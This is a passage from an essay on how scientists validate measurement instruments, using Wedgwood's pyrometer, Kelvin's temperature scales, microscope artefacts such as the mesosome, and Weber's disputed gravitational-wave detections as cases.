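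Chang asks how Wedgwood's critics could have known that any of these methods was better than his. He thinks each was as poorly established as the clay scale, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. The NYU slides reproduce Chang's collection of historical results, so readers can check how well the methods agreed.

| Melting point | Wedgwood's clay (°W) | His conversion (°F) | Rival methods (°F) | Today's value (°F) |
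|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 | 4717 | 1000–2233 | 1763 |
| Copper | 27 | 4587 | 1450–2548 | 1984 |
| Gold | 32 | 5237 | 1301–2590 | 1948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 1601–3479 | 2100–2190 |
| Soft iron | 174 | 23,665 | 3902–3988 | 2700–2900 |

The rivals agreed only loosely, with their highest figure for cast iron more than twice their lowest. But Wedgwood's figure is five times their highest, which gave his critics good reason to reject his conversion.

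The rivals may not have been as poorly founded as the clay. Chang is right in the sense that none of them had been tested in the heat of a kiln. But experimenters could compare platinum or air directly with a mercury thermometer at lower temperatures and see whether it expanded evenly there. Wedgwood could never make that comparison, because clay starts to shrink only at temperatures too high for mercury. Chang says that a new standard should agree with the old one where their ranges overlap. The clay scale was connected to the mercury scale only through the silver, and Chang compares the result to "a bridge made of three twisted planks".

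The soft iron figures show that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They gave 3988 and 3902 °F, a difference of about 2 per cent, and both were at least 1000 °F too high. For copper, two methods gave 2313 and 2295 °F, but copper melts at 1984 °F. The estimates were probably too high because most metals expand more and take more heat per degree as they get hotter, so assuming that either quantity is constant leads to overestimates of high temperatures. The methods' errors therefore tended to go in the same direction, even though the methods looked independent. Their agreement was strong enough evidence to reject a scale that was wrong by a factor of eight, but not to establish a melting point within a few hundred degrees.

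### Kelvin's two absolute scales

All of these methods defined temperature by the behaviour of some material. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought even Regnault's air thermometer had this flaw. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he called the air thermometer's scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though good enough for practical work. He wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular substance.

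He found one in Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines. Carnot imagined a gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas expands while taking in heat from a hot body, then keeps expanding with no heat going in or out until it cools to the temperature of a cold body. The piston then compresses the gas while it gives out heat to the cold body, and compresses it further with no heat going in or out until it returns to the temperature of the hot body. If there is no friction, and heat never flows across a difference in temperature, the engine is reversible, meaning it can also run backwards. Carnot proved that the work a reversible engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. If one reversible engine got more work from the same heat than another, it could drive the other backwards, return all the heat to the hot body and still have work left over.

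In 1848 Thomson defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat always produces the same amount of work. With his scale and the air thermometer's both set to 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, 20 °C on the air thermometer became 22.2 on his scale, and 200 became 180.4. His scale had no lowest temperature, because the point the air thermometer would mark as −273 was infinitely far down.

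Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering the engine comes out again at the bottom, like water going over a waterwheel. Thomson still accepted this in 1848, and called the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible", although he mentioned in a footnote that James Joule of Manchester disagreed. By 1851 Joule had convinced him. In 1854 the two men published a new definition based on the heat Q₁ that a reversible engine takes in at temperature T₁ and the heat Q₂ that it gives out at T₂:

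T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Suppose an ideal engine runs between boiling water and melting ice. It takes in 373 units of heat at the steam point and gives out 273 at the ice point, turning the other 100 into work. The ratio of the two temperatures is then 373/273. To keep the familiar size of a degree, set the interval between them at 100:

T_steam − T_ice = T_ice × (373/273 − 1) = T_ice × 100/273 = 100

So T_ice is 273 and T_steam is 373. If the engine instead gave out 310 units of heat to a lukewarm bath, the bath would be at 310. The zero of this scale is the temperature at which an engine would give out no heat.

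The two definitions are equally independent of any substance, but at 200 °C on the air thermometer they disagree by almost 20 degrees. Thermodynamics alone therefore did not determine which temperature intervals are equal, the question De Luc had tried to settle with his mixtures. Joule and Thomson (1854) point out in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* that temperature could be defined as any function of Carnot's function, which is the work that an ideal engine gets from a unit of heat, per degree of a very small temperature drop. They chose the reciprocal of Carnot's function, multiplied by a constant, because this nearly matched temperature counted from −273 °C on the air thermometer, the same instrument that the new definition would be used to correct.

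Simplicity is another reason to prefer that choice. The essay *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* points out that absolute temperature raised to the power of 2.7 would relate to all the same phenomena, but through more complicated laws.

### Correcting a thermometer with itself

Nobody could build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson needed a real instrument that would give the same temperatures. A gas thermometer would match them exactly if all the heat its gas absorbed while expanding at constant temperature became work. In a real gas, some of that heat goes into pulling the molecules apart.

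Joule and Thomson measured how far real gases depart from this ideal by forcing them through a porous plug. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature. In a later part of the series (1862), they reported that air at about 17 °C cooled by 0.0176 °C for each pound per square inch of pressure it lost, and carbon dioxide by 0.0833 °C, nearly five times as much.

From such measurements they calculated how much to correct an air thermometer. With both scales set to agree at 0 and 100 °C, the air thermometer reads 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C and 0.41 too low at 300 °C. The calculation also needed data on how air expands and compresses, and those data were poor. In 1854 they calculated the absolute temperature of melting ice from eight experiments as 273.68 degrees. With the engineer William Rankine's formula for the pressure of air, they got about 272.8 from the same experiments. The modern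 value, 273.15, is between the two.

The method looks circular because they had to measure the cooling in degrees, with the kind of thermometer they were trying to correct. They also assumed that air expands uniformly between 0 and 100 °C, partly because this was true "by the hypothesis of the air-thermometer".

Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier showed in the 1880s how to handle this. They wrote the law for a real gas as

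pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is the small departure from an ideal gas. The plug experiments gave

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

where p₀ is the standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. This formula needs the absolute temperature T, which is what they were looking for. They put in the air thermometer's reading instead, calculated φ, used it to correct the thermometer, and could then repeat the calculation with the corrected reading.

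Using the wrong T causes only a tiny error. At 300 °C and standard pressure, φ is about 0.00013. If the air thermometer is wrong by 0.41 degrees at that temperature, φ changes by about 0.2 per cent, which changes the final temperature by less than 0.0002 degrees. The second correction is therefore a few thousand times smaller than the first. Chang adds that a small first correction does not guarantee that the next will be smaller. Joule and Thomson stopped after one round. Strictly, someone should have shown that the corrections keep shrinking and that thermometers filled with different gases converge on the same scale.

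### Epistemic iteration

Chang considers this an example of epistemic iteration, and he finds the same pattern throughout the history of temperature. People relied on bodily sensation to build thermoscopes, then used thermoscopes to correct sensation. Isaac gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter but are warmer in summer. Makers used thermoscopes to establish the fixed points for numerical thermometers, which later showed that the boiling point is not really fixed. Finally, measurements with air thermometers helped establish the absolute scale, which was then used to correct the air thermometers.

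Sometimes a new stage adds to the old one without contradicting it, as when makers put numbers on a thermoscope. Chang calls this enrichment. When an investigation changes the beliefs it started from, he calls this self-correction. His example is a pair of scratched glasses, through which he can see well enough to find the scratches.

Daniel Fahrenheit's work on mixtures shows how self-correction works in a single experiment. He wanted the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold liquids, but the vessel also absorbed or gave out heat. To prevent this, he had to start the vessel at the temperature of the mixture, which he didn't know yet. According to the NYU slides, Chang's solution is to start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that temperature and repeat. For example, mixing three parts of water at 100 °C with one part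 at 0 °C should give 75 °C. If the vessel takes a tenth as much heat to warm as the water does and starts at 50 °C, the first three mixtures reach 72.7 °C, 74.8 °C and 75.0 °C.

This process can also settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the mixture loses two degrees to the air each time before anyone reads the thermometer. The readings are now 70.7, 72.6 and 72.8, and they stay at 72.8 with further repetition. Starting the vessel at a different temperature also leads to 72.8. Each repetition shrinks the error due to the vessel but not the error due to heat lost to the air. The corrections get smaller with or without the heat loss, so smaller corrections don't show that the answer is right. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out a similar constant error in a much longer history, such as that of temperature measurement.

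Chang bases his reply on the view that scientists can judge a scale by its consistency and precision, but not by its truth. He also argues that an abstract quantity like absolute temperature has no values until someone has found a successful way to measure it, so there are no existing values that the process could fail to match. This argument may work for the choice between Thomson's two definitions. It works less well for the mixture at 72.8 °C, where the experimenter has overlooked some heat.

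Isaac thinks measurement gives more than consistency. Scientists can make a classification fit by redrawing its categories, but they can't change the distance between two numbers. If repeated measurements get closer together, something in the world must be stable enough to allow it. He points out that physicists knew Avogadro's constant to two or three significant figures in Perrin's time and to nine by 2014. This is a good argument that the measurements respond to something real, but they may not respond only to the intended quantity. The reading of 72.8 is also stable, and it depends on the mixture and the draught in the room.

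*On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* treats agreement between methods as evidence that one underlying cause affects them all. A footnote, crediting the language model Claude Opus 4.5, adds that methods may instead agree because they track different properties that happen to vary together in the range tested. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the instruments differ more in design and agree over a wider range.

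This seems to be the most useful reply because it gives a way to deal with the problem. Someone who measured the mixture in an insulated flask, or worked out its temperature from the pressure of a gas, would have a good chance of noticing that 72.8 was too low. The soft iron figures show that two different methods may not be enough, particularly if nobody has asked which way each one is likely to err.

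### The kelvin since 2019

From 1954, the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature of water's triple point, where ice, liquid water and vapour exist together. Since 20 May 2019, the definition has instead fixed the Boltzmann constant, which relates the temperature of a substance to the energy of its particles, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

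Before the kelvin was redefined by fixing the Boltzmann constant, the international committee on thermometry asked for measurements of the constant by at least two fundamentally different methods, each with an uncertainty below three parts in a million. Physicists measured the speed of sound in a gas, the effect of a gas on an electric field, and the electrical noise in a resistor. They used the old kelvin for these measurements, and chose the constant's fixed value so that the size of the unit would not noticeably change. The triple point of water is still 273.16 K as far as anyone can tell, but this value is now measured rather than defined, with an uncertainty of about 0.0001 K.

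## Microscopes and the problem of artefacts

A bad microscope can show something that doesn't exist, whereas a bad thermometer gives the wrong number for a temperature that the water really has. Microscopists call something that looks like part of the object but comes from the lens, or from the way someone prepared the specimen, an artefact. Nobody can check the image against the cell with the naked eye, so microscopists needed other ways to tell artefacts from real structures.

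### The globules that better lenses removed

The philosopher Ian Hacking describes two of the main faults of early lenses in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Polishing a lens by random rubbing gives it a spherical surface. Rays through the edge of such a lens focus at a different distance from rays near the centre, so a point in the specimen looks like a smear. A simple lens also focuses red and blue light at different distances, which puts a blue blur around a sharp red image, or the reverse. In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He wrote that when people observe in obscure conditions, "each sees in his own way".

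Others did look at tissues through microscopes, and many saw globules. In 1823 Henri Milne-Edwards reported from Paris that muscle, nerve and other animal tissues all consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. This uniform size seemed good evidence for a universal building block. But a lens that turns every point into a small disc would also produce discs of much the same size in every tissue.

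Microscopists could decide between the two explanations by using better lenses. Opticians had known since the 1750s that combining two kinds of glass cancels most of the colour error, but they took decades to do this well in lenses small enough for a microscope. In 1827 the London wine merchant Joseph Jackson Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin examined tissues with a microscope that Lister had designed to reduce both faults. They found no globules in muscle, only fibres with fine stripes across them. If the globules had been real, they should have looked clearer through the better lenses, but they disappeared. Lister could judge his lenses without knowing anything about muscle, because a better lens turns a bright point into a smaller spot.

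According to Hacking, people were still seriously debating in the 1860s whether globules were artefacts. Tissues also contain some things that really are small and round, such as blood cells and fat droplets, which probably made the question harder to settle.

### Hacking's reasons for believing the pictures

Bas van Fraassen distinguished microscopes from telescopes. We could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but we can't shrink ourselves to look at a paramecium. He concluded that we do not see through a microscope, and that someone can accept the science done with it without believing in the tiny things it is supposed to reveal. Hacking replied in a 1981 paper, "Do We See Through a Microscope?", which he later reworked as the chapter.

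Hacking thinks optical theory is only a small part of the reason to trust what microscopes show. Microscopists were right about much of what they saw even while they had the wrong theory of their instrument. That lasted until 1873, when Ernst Abbe explained that the image forms when light passing straight through the specimen interferes with light that the specimen has diffracted, or spread out. Similarly, physicists first took the field emission microscope's pictures of molecules for shadows and later decided that they were diffraction patterns, but they went on trusting the same pictures.

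Hacking's first reason for trusting microscopes is that people can manipulate the specimens they are looking at. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell and inject fluid by turning a screw. Through the microscope, the biologist sees the needle go through the cell wall and the fluid come out of its tip. If the wall were an artefact, it would be strange for the needle to push against it and sometimes burst it. This is strong evidence, but only for parts of a cell large enough to inject.

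For smaller things, Hacking relies on comparing different kinds of microscope. Electron microscopes, which form images with electrons instead of light, show small dark dots in blood platelets. Biologists called the dots dense bodies, which meant only that electrons don't pass through them easily. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were artefacts. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then treated the slices with a fluorescent stain and photographed them with a light microscope. The letters let him find the same part of each cell in both pictures. The dots were in exactly the same places, and within five minutes of looking at the results Skaer knew that they weren't artefacts.

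Blocking electrons and giving off fluorescent light are unrelated physical processes. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same arrangement of dots when the platelet contained no matching structure. This is an argument from convergence, which philosophers often call robustness. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) opens with Charles Peirce's comparison of good reasoning to a cable, which can be strong even if each of its fibres is slender.

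Skaer put the same slices under both microscopes, so his comparison could rule out artefacts of the microscopes but not artefacts of the slicing. If cutting the platelets had produced the dots, both microscopes would have shown them. However, the dense bodies are also visible in the Cell Image Library's electron micrograph of a whole, unsliced platelet that had not been treated with preservatives, which is evidence that slicing did not produce them. Biologists now know that the dense bodies contain calcium, which blocks the electrons, along with serotonin and other substances.

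Hacking based another argument on the metal grid. To make one, a manufacturer draws a large grid in ink, writes a letter in each square, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Any kind of microscope then shows the original letters. Hacking says he knows this image is correct "because we made the grid to be just that way". For him to be wrong, the shrinking would have to produce something other than a grid, and a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope would all have to make it look like one.

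Van Fraassen could object that people trust the shrinking process partly because they check its products through microscopes, and Hacking admits this. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for the letters. The grid gives microscopists something close to ground truth at a very small scale. But it is made of tough metal with sharp edges, so it is a poor test of how well a microscope shows something soft, wet and transparent, or of what happens to a cell during preparation.

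*Experience Generalized* (2025) argues that Hacking asked the wrong question, because human sight is prone to illusions and so is a poor standard. It argues that an instrument should be judged by whether a physical process connects it to the object in a way that lets people infer the object's properties. In ptychography, for example, a microscopist records many blurred, slightly displaced images and a computer calculates a sharp one from them. Hacking was closer to this view than the criticism suggests, since he accepted that people see with a microscope that uses sound. But calculating a sharp image can introduce further artefacts, and a person would have little chance of noticing them by looking at the blurred originals.

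### The mesosome

The best-known artefact in the philosophy of science came from sample preparation. To see inside a bacterium with an electron microscope, biologists in the 1950s first killed it with a chemical fixative, usually osmium tetroxide, meant to hold everything in place. They then embedded it in a solid material and cut it into very thin slices.

In 1953 the microscopists Chapman and Hillier noticed folded membranes inside bacteria prepared in this way. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James found one in the middle of a *Bacillus* cell and called it a mesosome, or "middle body". Nanne Nanninga (2023) recalls the theories that followed in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, thought mesosomes were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the parts of animal and plant cells that supply energy. Antoinette Ryter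 cut bacteria into series of slices and found mesosomes touching the DNA. This led to a model in which a mesosome attaches the DNA to the cell membrane, then divides in two, separating the two copies of the DNA before the cell divides.

The evidence for mesosomes was plentiful and varied. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) recounts that Fitz-James used several fixation techniques and both electron and light microscopes. He also reported using a special stain to see mesosomes in living bacteria. Biochemists extracted mesosomes from several species and spent years testing them to find out what they did.

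Around 1967 Nanninga began studying bacteria by freeze-fracturing, which doesn't require a fixative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum and makes a metal copy of the broken surface to view in the electron microscope. Yeast cells frozen this way can grow again after thawing. Nanninga published a paper on the structure of mesosomes in frozen bacteria in 1968, but he eventually concluded that freeze-fractured cells did not contain mesosomes. They appeared when he treated the cells with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

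The second half of this experiment is important because freeze-fracturing could miss structures that were really there. Conrad Woldringh, who worked in the same laboratory, recalls in *The Bacterial Nucleoid* (2023) that frozen cells did not always show the nucleoid, the region containing a bacterium's DNA, probably because ice crystals had formed. Someone who believed in mesosomes could therefore say that freezing hid them too. But the same freezing and fracturing showed mesosomes clearly in cells that had been in osmium tetroxide, so the method could detect them. A believer could still claim that the fixative made a small existing structure easier to see, but this was a much weaker position.

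Nanninga's results met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences. He softened his conclusion in print, writing in 1971 only that "some care is needed" in interpreting mesosomes in fixed cells. Woldringh remembers the arguments in the laboratory as "emotional and unsolvable". Over the next decade other microscopists found that changing the fixative changed the mesosomes, and by the early 1980s most had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. Biologists now regard rapid freezing as the most reliable way to preserve fine structure, according to *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*.

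An artefact can still carry information about the specimen. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid*, biologists grew bacteria with and without a toxin and prepared both groups the same way. Structures resembling mesosomes were common in the poisoned bacteria and inconspicuous in the others. Other antibacterial substances have similar effects, presumably because a damaged membrane folds more easily. Mesosomes may therefore be a useful sign of damage, even though healthy living bacteria don't have them. This also means that a correlation between a supposed structure and something real does not show that the structure exists.

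### How much a second method adds

A short calculation shows why the variety of the early evidence was misleading. Suppose that a newly reported structure is equally likely to be real or an artefact. Each available method shows a real structure 90 per cent of the time, and an artefact 20 per cent of the time. After one sighting, the odds that the structure is real are

0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 to 1

This is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent. If a second method also shows the structure, and its errors have nothing to do with the first method's errors, the odds multiply by 4.5 again:

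4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 to 1

The probability is now about 95 per cent. If the two methods instead share every error, the second will always show whatever the first does, whether or not the structure is real, so the probability stays at 82 per cent.

Most real cases are in between. Suppose both methods use the same fixative, so that when the first shows an artefact, the second shows it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. The second sighting multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises to about 87 per cent.

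With the same numbers, an independent method misses a real structure 10 per cent of the time and an artefact 80 per cent of the time, so a miss divides the odds that the structure is real by eight.

| Evidence | If the sightings are independent | If the sightings share every error |
|---|---|---|
| One sighting | 82% | 82% |
| Two sightings | 95% | 82% |
| Three sightings | 99% | 82% |
| Two sightings, then a miss by an independent method | 72% | 36% |

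The last row may explain some of the heated argument over mesosomes. Two people could agree on every observation and still disagree on whether mesosomes were probably real, because one thought the earlier sightings were independent and the other thought they all came from the fixative. They could also disagree about how often freeze-fracturing misses real structures. If it misses half of them, failing to see mesosomes lowers the probability that they are real only from 82 per cent to 74. Nanninga's experiment with osmium tetroxide was valuable because it showed that freeze-fracturing did not usually miss mesosomes when they were present.

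Stegenga and Menon state the independence condition precisely. For two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ and a hypothesis H,

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold if H is false. In other words, once we know whether the structure is real, learning what one method showed should tell us nothing more about what the other will show. If this condition holds and each piece of evidence supports H, both together always support it more strongly than either alone.

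Using different physics does not guarantee this. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who finds a blond hair and some type A blood at a murder scene, both from the murderer. Half the suspects live in La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 per cent for the other suspects. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 per cent. This happens even though the tests for hair and blood share no assumptions. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, and shared errors are probably a much more common problem in laboratories than this one.

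### Whether convergence exposed the error

Historians and philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the mesosome. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome case discredits robustness as a test of what is real, as Sylvia Culp (1994) recounts in *Defending Robustness*. For 15 years, microscopists treated images from a variety of techniques as evidence for a structure that those techniques were producing. Rasmussen also thought they judged experiments circularly, since they relied on the right result to identify good techniques and on good techniques to identify the right result.

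Culp replied that Rasmussen had stopped reading too early. She argued that, across the research literature as a whole, the more robust body of data ended up supporting the sceptics, and that this justified microscopists in rejecting mesosomes. Robert Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, disagreed with her about how the microscopists had reasoned. He thinks they worked out which way of preparing bacteria was reliable and then believed what it showed, without giving any special weight to agreement between methods.

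Rasmussen is right about the early years, when agreement between techniques made people more confident in a mistake. But the techniques shared preparation steps, so this is evidence against trusting agreement without checking for independence, not against convergence in general. Hudson's account fits Nanninga's experiment well, because Nanninga found the step that produced the mesosomes rather than outnumbering the earlier pictures with new ones. It is harder for Hudson to explain how anyone knows which process is reliable without ground truth. Part of the answer in this case was that yeast could survive freezing, which is separate evidence about freezing. *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique* offers a way to combine the two views, arguing that even one technique can give robust results if several independent arguments show that it works.

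Hudson later went further in his book *Seeing Things*, claiming that scientists who have found their most reliable method can ignore the rest. Jacob Stegenga, reviewing the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, objects that this would mean throwing away good evidence. If one small randomised trial found that a drug reduces deaths by 2 per cent, but ten large studies of a less reliable kind found that it increases them by 1 per cent, a doctor should not ignore the ten studies. Stegenga concludes that robustness is useful but fallible.

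Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, makes two further objections. One is that independence is too easy to get. If a structure is real, repeating an experiment with a trivial change counts as independent evidence, so a scientist could become almost certain of the structure by repeating nearly the same experiment many times. However, the objection covers only the case where the structure is real. If it is an artefact of the fixative, repeating the experiment with the same fixative will keep producing it, so the results are not independent in the sense that Stegenga and Menon require.

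His other, more serious objection is that ten witnesses who stood in different places and never spoke to each other might agree on a car's number plate because the driver has fitted a false one. Hudson therefore recommends using different methods to find different properties of an object and checking whether these fit together, as a sweet taste, white flesh and a crunchy texture together suggest an apple. This is good advice, and biologists learned more about dense bodies this way. But mesosomes had a coherent set of properties too: they consisted of membrane, touched the DNA and seemed to divide at the right time. Checking for coherence did not prevent the mistake, because the fixative had influenced many of the observations.

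Some philosophers prefer to define the value of varied evidence without using probabilities. Jonah Schupbach proposes asking which rival explanation a new method can rule out, an approach whose limits Harris (2025) examines in *Robustness Reexamined*. This question is often easier for laboratory scientists to answer. Any microscopist could have listed the steps common to every mesosome sighting and tried leaving one out, though few could have said how strongly the errors of two fixation techniques were correlated.

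A conclusion can be correct even when all the tests supporting it share a step that could have misled them. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that the substance carrying inherited traits between bacteria was DNA, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its destruction by an enzyme that breaks down DNA. Critics pointed out that all six tests used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 per cent undetected protein. The conclusion was correct, but the critics were right that six tests on one extract could not rule out that a trace of protein was responsible. High-temperature pyrometers could similarly agree on a melting point while all erring in the same direction. Two sparse autoencoders with the same design may also agree on the features they find in a language model because of that design.

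## Gravitational-wave detectors and planted signals

In the 1960s, nobody had observed a gravitational wave, and physicists did not know whether there was anything for their instruments to detect. Nobody had such doubts about whether hot water has a temperature or whether bacteria have an inside to look at. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space as they pass, but also implies that they are extremely weak by the time they reach the Earth.

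### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect gravitational waves with solid aluminium cylinders. A passing wave should make such a bar vibrate about 1660 times per second. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) describes how he hung the bars in vacuum chambers and attached crystals that turned their vibrations into electrical signals. The two main bars were 153 cm long, and Weber could measure movements of their ends smaller than a tenth of the width of a proton.

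Heat made the atoms in the bars jiggle, so the bars always vibrated slightly. Weber therefore looked for coincidences, in which the vibrations of two bars about 1000 km apart crossed a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other. In 1969 he reported 17 of them in 81 days. The following year, according to the American Physical Society's history *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, he claimed 311 in seven months, concentrated towards the centre of the Milky Way.

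Such numbers mean little without knowing how many coincidences to expect by chance. Suppose noise makes each bar cross its threshold 100 times a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the expected number of chance coincidences is

100 × 100 × (2 × 0.44 / 86,400) ≈ 0.1 per day

or about eight in 81 days. If the experimenter lowers the thresholds until each bar crosses 200 times a day, the number rises to 33. Weber could estimate the chance rate by delaying one bar's record relative to the other's, which removes real coincidences but leaves about as many accidental ones. But he did not define his thresholds consistently. An experimenter who tries several and reports the one with the largest excess can find a signal in pure noise, as two of his critics, James Levine and Richard Garwin of IBM, showed in a computer simulation.

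The energy involved was another reason for doubt. Levine and Garwin (1975) point out in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* that if the waves came from our galaxy, each event turned mass equal to a large fraction of the Sun's into gravitational radiation. At that rate, much of the galaxy would disappear in 100 million years, but it is about 10 billion years old.

Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported two of these null results, one at IBM after 18 days of data and one at Bell Labs after three months. But a detector may find nothing because it works badly, so Levine and Garwin tested theirs by planting signals. They put a metal plate near the end of the bar and applied a voltage, which pulled on the bar with a force they could calculate. They planted 100 pulses at random times,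 each with three times the bar's average thermal energy, and their usual computer program found 98 of them.

In 27 days of data from December 1973, only one pulse stood well above the noise. If waves as strong as the planted pulses had been arriving at Weber's 1970 rate, about 1.5 a day, the detector should have recorded about 39 pulses. In *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973), Garwin and Levine had already used Weber's own results to argue that his waves would be strong enough for IBM's single bar to detect. Weber had found ten times as many coincidences without a delay between his detectors' signals as with one, and they estimated that only waves of that strength could produce such a large excess. They allowed that the waves might have become rarer or weaker since 1970.

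Levine and Garwin also ran a null control by connecting their recorder to a signal generator instead of the bar. The recorder still registered about one large event a day, because two clocks in the electronics were out of step and the data channels sometimes swapped. Without this test, they might have reported these events as gravitational waves.

Weber's analysis contained a similar mistake. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found that Weber's program matched events at the beginning and end of each block of data with the next event in the other detector, even if it came later. According to a letter in *Physics Today* in December 1974, this error had created nearly all the coincidences on a four-day tape from June 1973. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, adds that Weber once reported coincidences between detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. No wave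 could have caused those, so they were evidence that his analysis could find an excess of coincidences in pure noise.

### The experimenter's regress

By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected Weber's claims. The sociologist Harry Collins, who had interviewed many of those involved, argued in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that experimental evidence alone could not have settled the dispute. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But to know which result a good detector should give, they would already have to know whether the waves are there. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. He contrasts it with a type of laser he had studied, where everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete.

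The physicists gave Collins some unscientific reasons for trusting or doubting each other's experiments, including personality, nationality and the prestige of a university. He inferred that no scientific criteria could decide the matter. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on the book, Feiten objects that people can use bad reasons even when good ones are available. But Collins also had evidence that good reasons weren't enough to end the argument. One physicist told him that an ordinary paper reporting no waves would have "sunk without trace", so his group wrote a more forceful one.

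Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies that Weber's critics had good reasons to reject his results without first knowing whether the waves existed. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Experiment in Physics* (1998), lists ways physicists check an experiment, such as testing whether a new spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen and ruling out other explanations for a result. None of these checks guarantees a correct result, but he thinks that together they clearly justified rejecting Weber's results.

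Calibration is central to his case. The critics could detect artificial pulses of known energy with the linear method of analysis they preferred, but neither they nor Weber could detect them with Weber's preferred nonlinear method. At IBM, the critics predicted the bar's next vibration from its last one and subtracted the prediction from the measurement, which left only the effect of new disturbances and noise. Weber admitted that the linear method was better at finding short pulses, and concluded that real waves must come in longer ones.

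To test this possibility, the critics analysed their own data with Weber's method, and Ronald Drever searched for longer pulses. Neither approach found anything. Weber also suggested that his bars might store energy which a weak wave could release, making the wave look stronger. Drever's group tested this by planting pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable in two months. They also planted trains of five equal pulses. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have looked larger than the last, but all five looked about the same.

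Franklin also stresses that the groups behind the six failed replications exchanged data and programs and confirmed each other's results. He admits that no formal rule sets how many errors or failed replications should discredit an experiment, but he still considers the physicists' judgement reasonable.

Collins answers that calibration assumes the planted pulse affects the bar in nearly the same way as a real wave. The electrostatic pulse pulled on one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on all of it. One physicist tried to avoid this problem by rotating a small bar near the detector, so that its changing gravity would make the detector vibrate. Weber and Joel Sinsky had done something similar years earlier with a small vibrating cylinder, which Physics Today says they stressed "almost to the breaking point". Collins argues that Weber could have rejected even these tests, because the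 gravity of a nearby moving object is different from a wave that has travelled across space. He thinks Weber weakened his own position by accepting the electrostatic pulses. He also denies ever calling the critics irrational.

Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this case is unusual, since physicists rarely have reason to doubt that a calibration signal resembles the real one. Collins is right that no artificial pulse can prove how a detector would respond to something nobody has observed. But Weber's position would have been weak even if he had rejected every calibration, because he would still have had to explain the programming error, the four-hour gap, and why his method found waves in his data but not in anyone else's.

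Collins's account fits the end of the dispute better. In 1976 Weber published evidence that his excess of coincidences persisted over a wide range of thresholds, and Franklin reports that nobody tried to answer it. By then the critics had stopped listening to Weber, though they had good reasons.

### Moving the mirrors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms 4 km long and measures tiny changes in the difference between their lengths. If Lx and Ly are the lengths of the arms and L is their average, the quantity that the analysts study is the strain:

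h = (Lx − Ly) / L

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) explains how LIGO's staff plant signals in the detectors, a practice called hardware injection. They shine an extra laser of varying brightness on the mirror at the end of one arm. The pressure of the light moves the mirror in the same pattern as a gravitational wave would, such as one from two merging black holes. A sensor measures the reflected light, so the staff know how hard the laser pushed the mirror. The analysts then check whether they can find the signal and work out its properties.

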